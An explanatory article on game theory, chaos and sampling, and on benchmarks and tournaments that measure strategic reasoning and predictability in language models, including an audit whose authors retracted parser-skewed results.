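# Does strategic reasoning make frontier AI systems predictable or chaotic?

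## What are strategic reasoning, predictability and chaos?

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out what other agents will do, knowing that they may be doing the same. Chess players do it, and so do firms that set a price with a rival's reply in mind. Frontier language models, the most capable AI systems that read and write text, can now do it too. The people who have to check these systems' work, and stop them if necessary, need to know whether this ability makes the systems easier or harder to predict. It could make them easier to predict, because an observer can calculate the choice of a player who always picks the best move. But a player who benefits from surprise has a reason to be unpredictable, and players who keep adjusting to one another may never settle into a pattern that an observer could learn.

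The vocabulary for this question comes from game theory and from the mathematics of chaos.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

In the technical sense, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a description of a game needs at least the players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. These numbers are called payoffs. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, each can keep left or keep right, and each gets a payoff of, say, 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide.

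In a zero-sum game, such as two-person poker, one player wins whatever the other loses. The drivers' game is not zero-sum, since both gain by passing and both lose by colliding.

A best response is the action that gives a player the best outcome against a given strategy of the other players. If the oncoming driver keeps left, the best response is to keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria, so a visitor can't work out which side to drive on from game theory alone. Theorists use equilibria both to advise players on what they should do and to forecast what they will do, and the right advice can differ from the right forecast.

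A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a penalty taker might shoot left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent. In some games, such as matching pennies, players randomise so that their opponents can't predict what they will do. Theorists disagree about how literally to take the randomness. On one interpretation, the player actually chooses by something like a coin toss. On another, the probabilities describe only the opponents' uncertainty about a choice the player may have made firmly, in which case a better-informed observer could predict it more accurately than those probabilities allow.

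### The prisoner's dilemma, once and a hundred times

Two accomplices sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which game theorists call cooperating with the other prisoner, or confess, which they call defecting. The payoffs below are one possible set, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

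A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

In a repeated game, the same players meet repeatedly and remember the earlier rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the idea to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the dilemma 100 times in a row. Repetition lets players reward and punish each other. For example, a player using the strategy "grim" cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. With the payoffs in the table, a player who defects against grim gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later round. Two grim players therefore have no reason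 to defect as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half.

A known last round changes the players' best choices because they can reason backward from it. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define backward induction as starting from the final moves of a game, working out the best choice there, taking that choice as given and stepping back to the move before. In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 100 rounds, nothing follows round 100, so both players defect. Round 99 then cannot influence round 100, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 100 points but would have had 300 if both had always cooperated.

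People mostly do not play this way. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Rationality alone does not guarantee defection either. A rational player may do better by cooperating if she sees even a slight chance that the other player will do something besides defect, or if she suspects that the other player has such doubts about her. A forecast by backward induction therefore depends on what each player believes about the other's beliefs, which an observer usually cannot see.

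### Level-k reasoning and the two-thirds game

Level-k reasoning is a model of players who think about each other for a few steps and then stop. A level-0 player does not reason about others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

The standard illustration is a guessing game. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each pick a number from 0 to 100. In four of the ten sessions, whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13). A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and might pick any number, so we can take the level-0 average to be 50. Level-1 players then pick 33.3, level-2 players 22.2, level-3 players 14.8, level-4 players 9.9, and level-k players 50 × (2/3)^k. These numbers shrink towards 0.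 Everyone picking 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, because if anyone picks a positive number, whoever picked the highest could have done better by going lower.

In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, nobody chose 0. Almost half the choices were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The mean was 36.73, so the winning target was about 24.5. A player who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost, while one who stopped at level 2 would have come close. Choices fell over the next three rounds, as the groups saw the results of each round, but Nagel did not find that players reasoned more deeply. The most common depth was still two steps, now counted from the previous round's average.

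The result has held up. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean proposal of 36.56 among 72 University of Virginia students who played the game. Each student wrote a message to persuade a partner, which revealed their reasoning. Eleven of the 72 showed no strategic thinking, and their proposals averaged 49.82 and varied widely. Three students identified 0 as the equilibrium.

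The model's weak point, though, is its assumption about level 0. In another game, two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount, plus 20 more for landing exactly one below the opponent. Level 0 presumably takes 20, level 1 takes 19, and level 2 takes 18. Experimenters have also put the ten numbers in a row of boxes in scrambled order and paid the bonus for choosing the box just left of the opponent's. In one such layout, many people choose 19 or 20, even though 19 is the level-9 choice. It is hard to believe that so many people think nine steps ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the standard model assumes the wrong starting point, since only 12 of the 31 players they classed as non-strategic in this version chose 20. Any claim that a player "reasons at level 3" therefore depends on an assumption about what level-0 players choose.

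Two related models are cognitive hierarchy and quantal response. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats textbook level-k, where a player responds only to the level directly below, as a limiting case. In quantal response, choice is noisy, so better actions are more likely but not certain. When the parameter λ is 0, the player chooses at random. As λ rises, errors become rarer and the player's choices approach perfect best response.

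### The next action, the frequency and the outcome

The average guess in the two-thirds game hardly differs between Nagel's sessions and the Virginia ones, but it is a poor predictor of any particular student's guess. Predicting the next action is a different task from predicting the frequency of actions, and an observer can be very good at one and bad at the other.

Predicting the outcome is yet another task. In formal game theory, an outcome is the full list of everyone's actions, but forecasters usually mean something less detailed, such as who wins or whether a deal closes. A club player facing a top chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict the winner with near certainty. Conversely, someone may know that a negotiator accepts nine offers in ten and still have no idea whether tomorrow's talks will succeed.

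The kind of predictability an overseer needs depends on how much damage a single action can do. A forecast that one action in a thousand will be harmful may be accurate, but it is of little use if that action is irreversible and nobody can tell when it will come.

### Noise, deliberate randomising and chaos

Behaviour can be hard to predict for different reasons. One is noise, which is variation that serves nobody's purpose, such as when a hand slips or a tired player overlooks a card. With enough observations, we can learn how often these mistakes happen, but not when the next one will.

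Deliberate randomising can look just the same in a record of past moves, but its probabilities come from a different source. The penalty taker's 60–40 split is meant to keep the goalkeeper guessing, so it depends on the payoffs and may shift when they do. Someone who knows the payoffs may be able to work out the split before the first kick.

Chaotic systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are deterministic, which means that the present state fixes the next one exactly, without randomness. They are also nonlinear (effects are not proportional to causes) and aperiodic (the behaviour never settles into a repeating cycle), and they show sensitive dependence, which means that a tiny difference in starting conditions grows into a large difference in behaviour. A simple example is the logistic map, which *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026)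 describes as a former model of insect populations. The map takes a number x between 0 and 1, computes 4x(1 − x), and repeats the calculation with the result. Each value is easy to calculate from the previous one, but two starting points that differ in the sixth decimal place usually lead to very different values within about twenty steps. Players who learn from each other by fixed, non-random rules can also behave chaotically.

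The clearest way to tell noise from chaos is to restart the system from exactly the same state. A chaotic system will repeat its path exactly, but a noisy one will not. A single recording helps less because, as Farid points out, noise and chaos both spread a signal across a broad range of frequencies, while periodic motion produces sharp peaks at particular frequencies.

The divergence rate, λ, measures how fast two nearly identical runs separate:

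d(t) ≈ d(0) · exp(λt)

Here d(0) is the gap at the start and d(t) is the gap after t steps. The gap grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The Lyapunov exponent is the exact form of λ, defined for vanishingly small gaps and very long runs. For the map above, λ is about 0.693 per step, so the gap doubles at each step on average. A gap of 0.000001 becomes about 0.001 after ten steps and about 1 after twenty. By then it is as wide as the whole range of the map, so the formula no longer applies and the forecast is worthless. Making the initial gap a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only about ten steps. For the same reason, weather forecasts have a finite horizon however good the instruments are.

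Here λ is the divergence rate, and a larger value means a shorter prediction horizon. In quantal response, λ is a different parameter, for which a larger value means fewer errors.

### How a language model produces an action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the software samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

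The temperature, T, sets how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by T, and each token's probability is then proportional to exp(logit/T). Suppose a model playing the prisoner's dilemma has only two options, "cooperate" with a logit of 2 and "defect" with a logit of 1. It cooperates 73 percent of the time at T = 1, 88 percent at T = 0.5, and 62 percent at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. The formula has the same form as the usual quantal response formula, with 1/T in place of λ, but a logit is a score for a piece of text and does not necessarily reflect the action's payoff.

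Temperature affects more than the final word. Farid ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on one prompt at three temperatures. At 0.3 it began repeating itself every 19 tokens, at 0.9 it wrote coherent text, and at 1.6 the text became incoherent.

Sampling therefore adds noise to everything a model does at ordinary settings. The same randomness could also let the model play a mixed strategy, if its probabilities match those the strategy requires.

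Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In a game, the action may then be a few tokens at the end of several thousand, each of which was input to all the later ones. One different word early on can change the argument and therefore the move. Farid notes that if generation has a positive divergence rate λ, an early error of size δ grows to roughly δ · exp(λK) over the next K tokens. Greedy decoding removes the random draws but would not stop that growth, so a slightly different prompt could still lead to a different move.

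## How is strategic reasoning in language models measured?

Researchers measure strategic reasoning by having a language model play games and recording its moves. They describe the rules in a prompt and ask for an action in a fixed format, and a program called a parser extracts the action from the reply. One research group may count wins, while another uses the same record of moves to estimate how many steps ahead the model thinks.

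### Win rates and ratings

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores models mainly by whether they win. Its ten games include tic-tac-toe, Connect-4, a small version of poker, a blind auction and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models played against each other, against a program that moved at random and, in most games, against a tree-search program that ran 1,000 simulations to choose each move. Each pairing played 50 matches, with each side going first in half of them. A model's score is its points minus its opponent's, divided by their combined total, so a model that wins 30 matches and loses 20 scores 0.2.

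GPT-4 and other models of that period lost almost every match against tree search in games like Connect-4, which involve no hidden information or chance. They did much better in games with dice or hidden information. Luck may explain part of this difference, since it lets the weaker player win some matches.

Duan and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a match. If the gap is Δ points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), or 57 percent for a gap of 50 points. Detecting an edge that small would take 356 matches between two models, by a conservative formula that Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) use in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

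Playing more matches would not show why a model wins, though. The model may have worked out what the opponent would do, remembered a good opening, or faced an opponent who blundered.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a player loses, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent who knows its strategy and best-responds to it. Suppose a model plays rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent, and the winner of each round takes 1 point from the loser. The opponent can work out what each reply would earn per round:

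- always rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- always paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3
- always scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

In this rock-paper-scissors example, the best response to the model's strategy is paper, which gains an average of 0.3 points a round. That average gain is the model's exploitability. It would be zero if the model played the equilibrium strategy of choosing each action a third of the time.

Comparing a model's probabilities directly with the equilibrium ones, instead of measuring exploitability, can be misleading when little is at stake. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of matching pennies with shrinking stakes. As long as the stakes are above zero, the only equilibrium is to play heads half the time. At zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a solver may well return "always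 heads". The equilibrium used for comparison can therefore jump, while exploitability shrinks smoothly to zero along with the stakes. Nie and colleagues prove that exploitability never changes by more than twice the largest change in any payoff.

They ask the model for both players' strategies and calculate how far the pair is from equilibrium, which they call the equilibrium residual. If A is the table of the row player's payoffs, p the row player's strategy and q the column player's, then:

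residual = max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pᵀA)_j

The first term is the most the row player could earn against q. The second is what the row player would earn from p if the column player best-responded. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium. Nie and colleagues then divide the residual by twice the range of the payoffs and count a game as solved if the result is below 0.10. This standard is fairly lenient. In rock-paper-scissors, a 50/30/20 strategy paired with an equilibrium strategy for the other player would score 0.3/4 = 0.075 and pass.

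The researchers mostly tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. It answered perfectly on textbook games that it could recognise by name. On unnamed tables of random payoffs, it solved 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even though the researchers kept the best of its four attempts at each game. A simple rule, choosing the action with the best worst case, solves 72 percent of the two-action games. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success on the two-action games from 34 to 10 percent.

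Nie and colleagues explain their results by three regimes:

- **Semantic lookup.** The model recognises a game and recalls its solution, which would explain why it does well on named games and badly on unnamed ones.
- **Learned approximate computation.** After training on solved games with two and three actions, the model solved 61 percent of five-action games, or 33 percent if only its first attempt counted. Its answers were about as good when the researchers shuffled the rows and columns, so it had probably learned something more general than where to look in the table.
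- **Output-interface failure.** At about 12 actions per player, even the trained models solved almost nothing. The size of the table was not the whole problem, because they still solved about 95 percent of three-action games when the researchers hid them in a 12-by-12 table by adding clearly inferior actions.

The name of the last regime is only partly right, because it implies that the model knows the answer but cannot write it down properly. After the model was trained to write out its working, 93 percent of its 12-action answers were in a valid format, but it still solved only 4 percent of the games. Results from a nine-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence about what frontier models can calculate.

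Exploitability also has limits that don't depend on the model. It doesn't measure how well a player profits from an opponent's mistakes. A player who mixes evenly in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of zero but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Estimating exploitability from actual play also takes many rounds. In 24 rounds, a player who mixes evenly will play rock 12 times or more about 7 percent of the time, and will then look like the 50 percent player above. The most important limit for forecasting is that frequencies leave out the order of moves. A model that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, as an even mixer would, but anyone who notices the cycle can beat it every round.

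*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to using equilibrium as a measure at all, because it assumes perfect rationality and a model's distance from it doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have stopped reasoning one step too early, or it may have reasoned far enough and then chosen carelessly.

### Depth of reasoning

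Researchers measure depth of reasoning by finding the level-k player who would have made the same choice as the model. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) does this with a version of the guessing game that Nagel ran in classrooms, a related two-person guessing game, and the 11–20 game. Economists have written about these games for years, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

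Many other games cannot separate the levels. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, players at every level from 1 upwards defect. In another game, two players each claim some of ten coins and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player claims the remaining 3, a level-2 player expects that and claims 7, and the claims keep alternating at higher levels. An observer who sees a claim of 3 therefore cannot tell whether the player is at level 1, 3 or 5. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, show that a negotiation game other researchers had used to test models has this flaw, at least in simplified form.

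They call a game level-k distinguishable if every level up to some maximum leads to a different action. They adapted three existing games to meet this condition and designed a new one, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 extra points for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. Level 0 picks 20, and the higher levels follow from there:

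| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

Level 3 now picks 11, level 4 picks 18, and level 5 picks 15. Level 4 jumps to 18 because undercutting an 11 is no longer worthwhile. Picking 8 would earn 8 + 10 = 18 points, but picking 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, so the game can only identify levels up to 9.

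The jumps also prevent a model from finding the right answer by repeating the same subtraction. In the adapted 11–20 game, the sequence runs 70, 68, 66 and so on, so a model could find the level-8 answer by subtracting 2 eight times, without reasoning about the other players. In the ring, a model that keeps subtracting 3 picks 8 at level 4, which is wrong.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, and the model had to reason exactly one level deeper. In the ring, three of the models did so in 71 to 87 percent of trials. Sonnet did so in 41 percent, but it was within one level of the target in 98 percent. Its individual best responses were mostly correct, but it often took the wrong number of steps.

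Sonnet's errors appear when the target is deeper than level 4, which is also where the prompts switch from describing the opponents in ordinary language ("basic strategic thinkers") to naming their level. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show whether Sonnet has trouble with depth or with the new wording.

In the other condition, the model got no description of the opponent but could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained random errors. Even at the lowest error setting, where Zhang and Sarkar say the opponent's level can be reliably worked out from the moves, accuracy was only 55 to 66 percent in the ring and below 3 percent in a bargaining game. This condition is probably closer to real strategic situations, where opponents rarely announce how deeply they think. Nagel measured something slightly different from both conditions, the depth that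 people chose when told nothing about the other players.

### Quantal response

A depth score assumes that a player always picks the best response for its level. Quantal response allows for mistakes. The usual formula gives the probability of choosing action a as:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. Researchers record how often a model chooses each action and find the λ that best fits those frequencies. If there are two actions and their payoffs differ by one unit, a player with λ = 1 chooses the better one 73 percent of the time, and a player with λ = 2.5 chooses it 92 percent of the time.

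The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Suppose one action pays a dollar more than the other and a model picks the better action 73 percent of the time, so λ = 1. If we write the same payoffs in cents, the gap becomes 100 units and λ falls to 0.01, even though the model behaves exactly as before and is no less rational. We therefore can't compare λ between games with different payoffs unless we first put the payoffs on a common scale.

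Lowering the sampling temperature affects choices in much the same way as raising λ, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell how much of the randomness comes from the model's view of the game and how much from the sampling software.

Jia and colleagues combine quantal response with depth of reasoning. They treat a model's answers as if they came from a population of players at different levels, where the share at level k is τ^k · e^(−τ) / k! and τ is the average depth. If τ is 1, for example, 37 percent of players are at level 0, 37 percent at level 1 and 18 percent at level 2. A level-k player responds to the lower levels with precision λ = γk, where γ adjusts for the difficulty of the context. Jia and colleagues estimated τ and γ separately for each game, for 22 models and 13 one-shot games.

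This result is more informative than a win rate because it helps explain the model's choices. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, led in most games, but smaller models matched or beat them in some. Telling models to think step by step helped weaker ones and sometimes hindered stronger ones.

But the explanation depends on its assumptions. In a prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 prefers to defect, so a deeper player differs from a shallower one mainly in making fewer errors, a difference the formula assumes. Zhang and Sarkar criticise this kind of work for relying on familiar games without checking that each level leads to a different action.

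### An audit that reversed its own results

Pechon-Elkins and Chun first released their paper in early 2026 as *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. They later checked the results against the raw transcripts, withdrew many of the results and changed the title. The data come from 1,855 games between seven models.

In their bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but a player loses points if the opponent challenges their bluff. The paper's first version gave an equilibrium bluffing rate of 0.340 for players holding 3 or less, and reported that the models came within 4 percent of it. But the authors had derived that rate from different payoffs than the game used. In the equilibrium they now report for the actual game, players holding 1 or 2 always bluff and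 everyone else is honest, so the bluffing rate among players holding 3 or less is 2/3.

The average bluffing rate appeared to match the target of 0.340 because empty replies were recorded as honest moves. The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The parser then filled in a default move without warning. In the bluffing game, the default was an honest-looking claim of 1, which made up 99.5 percent of the moves recorded for Kimi K2 and 86 percent of those for GPT-5-mini. In the genuine replies, the bluffing rate was between 0.48 and 0.64.

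In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, blank replies counted as defections by default. The paper's first version credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing", but 78 percent of the model's replies were blank. The authors have retracted that profile. They also withdrew a correlation of −0.95 between skill at reading a partner and skill at bluffing, because only four models had enough valid data on both, too few to settle whether the skills are related.

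The paper still reports estimates of λ but makes weaker claims about them. It no longer compares them with human values, and it now treats λ as a summary of how well one particular formula fits rather than as a measure of rationality. Even the corrected estimates for the bluffing game rely on the old, mistaken payoffs. λ can also be misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is approximately 0 for the six models with usable data, which should mean random choice, yet about nine in ten genuine replies were cooperative. This is probably because the payoff formula in the fit usually ranks defection higher, so steady cooperation looks like a failure to respond to payoffs.

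### Tests for memorised solutions

A model that has read about the prisoner's dilemma thousands of times can give the textbook answer without reasoning. Researchers check for this by changing a familiar game so that the textbook answer no longer applies, or by changing the names used in it so that the model is less likely to recognise the game.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on variants of a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, players get 4 points each for mutual cooperation, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6. One variant swaps these two numbers, so defecting is no longer always better and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Another keeps the payoffs but renames the actions. The models tested are older ones, including DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3, Mistral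 Large and three generations of Claude Sonnet.

The new names had little effect on the stronger models but made Mistral Large more erratic. The new payoffs caused more difficulty. Many models moved towards cooperation, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often failed to take full advantage of it. They may have been repeating the old answer, or they may have doubted that their partners would cooperate. After the swap, defecting is still the best response for a player who thinks the other will cooperate less than a third of the time.

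Georgousis and colleagues had language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors that tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. Many models still played each action about a third of the time. An opponent who always played paper would gain an average of 0.67 points a round against them, so this is evidence that they had not adjusted to the new payoffs. The paper describes the right adjustment as a shift towards the actions with higher rewards, which is misleading. The new equilibrium is 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors. Rock is too risky to play often, so paper has less to beat, and scissors never incurs the tripled loss. A scorer who looked for more rock or paper would mark equilibrium play as wrong.

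Researchers can also change a game's story while keeping its payoffs the same. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this drastically changed a model's strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried it with their bluffing game, using the original prompt, a formal description and a bare list of payoffs. In their corrected results, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 percent of the time under all three prompts, while GPT-4o-mini went from 8 percent with the original to 67 percent with the formal description and 65 percent with the bare list. The story may not be the only cause of that change, since only the original prompt used the word "bluff" and the new ones displayed the range of legal claims more prominently. Their first version had reported that bluffing vanished under the new prompts, because a bug counted missing data as no bluffing.

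### What a score licenses

A good score on an unfamiliar game is decent evidence that a model can do the reasoning the game requires when a prompt asks for it. It doesn't show that the model will do so unprompted, or in a negotiation where nobody has written down the payoffs. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the model may have answered in the wrong format or run out of tokens.

Scores may also be a poor guide to how a model would perform with more resources. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these studies have typically used models without tools or added reasoning methods. An agent that can run code could use a standard solver to find the exact equilibrium from a 12-by-12 payoff table, even if the model does badly on its own.

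Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried to predict language models' choices, testing their predictions on choices they had left out of the fitting. A fixed bluffing rate for each language model did at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model they tried. An overseer can use this rate to forecast how often a model will bluff in the same game with the same prompt, but not in which round it will bluff. For a model like GPT-4o-mini, the rate may be badly wrong if someone rewrites the prompt.

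## How well do current models reason strategically?

The best current models play small, newly invented betting games almost as well as an exact solver. They are worse at randomising, and they have not yet gained much from reasoning about their opponents. Most of the evidence comes from a tournament in *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve language models played card games that a program had just generated. The models could use general knowledge of poker, but they could hardly have memorised the solutions to these games.

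### One game out of fifty

All the tournament games are two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. A program built each one by choosing the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order, the special roles and the scoring rules at random. It threw out games that ran too long or heavily favoured one seat, keeping 2,000 of the 12,351 it tried. The researchers then picked 50 of these that differed from each other as much as possible.

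One of the 50 uses only eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. The players, Alice and Bob, start with 10 chips each, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards each. The deal then runs as follows:

1. Certain hands give a player a secret role and a look at one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets one if she holds three clubs, for example.
2. The players bet any amount, up to all their chips.
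3. If nobody folds and both have more than 3 chips left, each may peek at an opposing card, at a 50 percent risk of paying a chip. Each then draws a card, and the player with more chips gets another peek.
4. The players bet again, this time 1 chip only.
5. If either player holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and chips change hands depending on the combination. If Alice holds a king, each player may also swap a random card with the other.
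6. The hand with the most points wins the pot.

A king counts 13 points but carries a penalty of 3, so it is worth no more than a 10. A pair of jacks earns a bonus of 3, so it beats a pair of queens by 25 to 24. A player who plans ahead will not risk a chip on the optional peek in step 3, because once both players have drawn, they hold all eight cards between them and each can work out the other's hand by elimination before the next bet.

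The researchers scored every game on five axes of complexity, using simulated play between simple programs and no language models:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is how much the choice between actions depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- Opponent dependence is how much that choice depends on who the opponent is.
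- Information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when it plans.
- Precision is the cost of a near miss, such as betting 3 chips when 4 would be best.

The eight-card game ranks above 88 percent of the 50 games on temporal contingency. But this axis reflects both planning and the effect of cards the player can't see. A single bet on a hidden coin toss would get the maximum score, even though it involves no planning.

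### The leaderboard

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. After the researchers removed failed matches, 40,412 remained. The models had no access to their opponents' identities or to earlier deals.

The ratings come from a simple formula:

margin = α_i − α_j + error

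Here α_i and α_j are the ratings of models i and j in chips per game, and the margin is i's gain minus j's. If i wins 3 chips from j, the margin is 6. The researchers required the ratings to add up to zero and chose the ones that best fit all the margins.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
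| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

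GPT-6 Astra's rating is 3.28 above Llama's, so we would expect it to win about 1.6 chips from Llama per deal. Its lead over the next three models is much less certain. It broke almost exactly even with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its higher rating comes largely from 100 paired deals against Claude Fable 5.1, which it beat by an average margin of 0.84. Without those deals, its rating would be roughly 0.63, level with the next three. Ranking the models by wins instead of chips also changed the order somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two lists (1 would mean the same order).

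The weakest models mostly make fairly basic mistakes. More than half of the gap between the bottom three and the top six comes from deals in which the bottom three hold weak cards, and the mistake that loses them the most is calling a bet with a bad hand.

The gap between the best and worst model grows from 3.3 chips per game overall to 5.6 on the eight hardest games. The researchers partly fitted their measure of hardness to the models' results, which could exaggerate this growth, but the gap was still 5.2 chips on the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a score computed without language models. Higher stakes explain more of the growth. When the researchers rescaled each game by how much its payoffs vary under random play, the gap on the hardest games fell from 1.7 to 1.35 times the overall gap, and on their most conservative scale it was 1.12 times. Harder games probably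 separate the models more, but by less than the chip counts suggest. Even on the hardest games, the uncertainty intervals of the top six models overlap.

Extra thinking may also help. Four models each won more chips at a high reasoning setting than at a low one. However, the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that result comes from three games.

### From the leaderboard to new games

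An observer who knows the models' ratings can forecast their ranking on new games very well. Shadarevian and colleagues generated ten new games and wrote down each model's expected strength before play began. Over 440 matches, the rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 on ten generated card games without betting.

The models also played six games built outside the betting-game generator: three card games, a board game on hexagonal tiles, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. The rank correlation with the leaderboard was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game and 0.95 for all six combined. General ability explains only part of this, since LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, had a correlation of 0.72 with the combined results. In the negotiation, the stronger models claimed a larger share of each deal. They also tended to create more total value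 for the two sides, but this link was weaker.

These correlations cover only ten models, and one that is far behind the rest accounts for some of the agreement. A model's rank can also vary widely between games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but sixth to eighth in the three card games.

The same is true within the original 50. The variance in a model's strength from game to game is about a third of the variance between the models' overall ratings. Without Llama, which loses at almost every game, the ratio is about two-thirds, although the interval is very wide (0.14 to 1.31). A game's five complexity scores explain only about a third of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's strength across games, and some of the remainder is sampling noise. Ratings therefore predict well who will win over many games, but are much less reliable for a particular game.

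### Against perfect play

The researchers computed an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against it. In a zero-sum game, the best anyone can do on average against an equilibrium player is break even, provided each side plays both seats equally often. The five frontier models roughly broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95 percent interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

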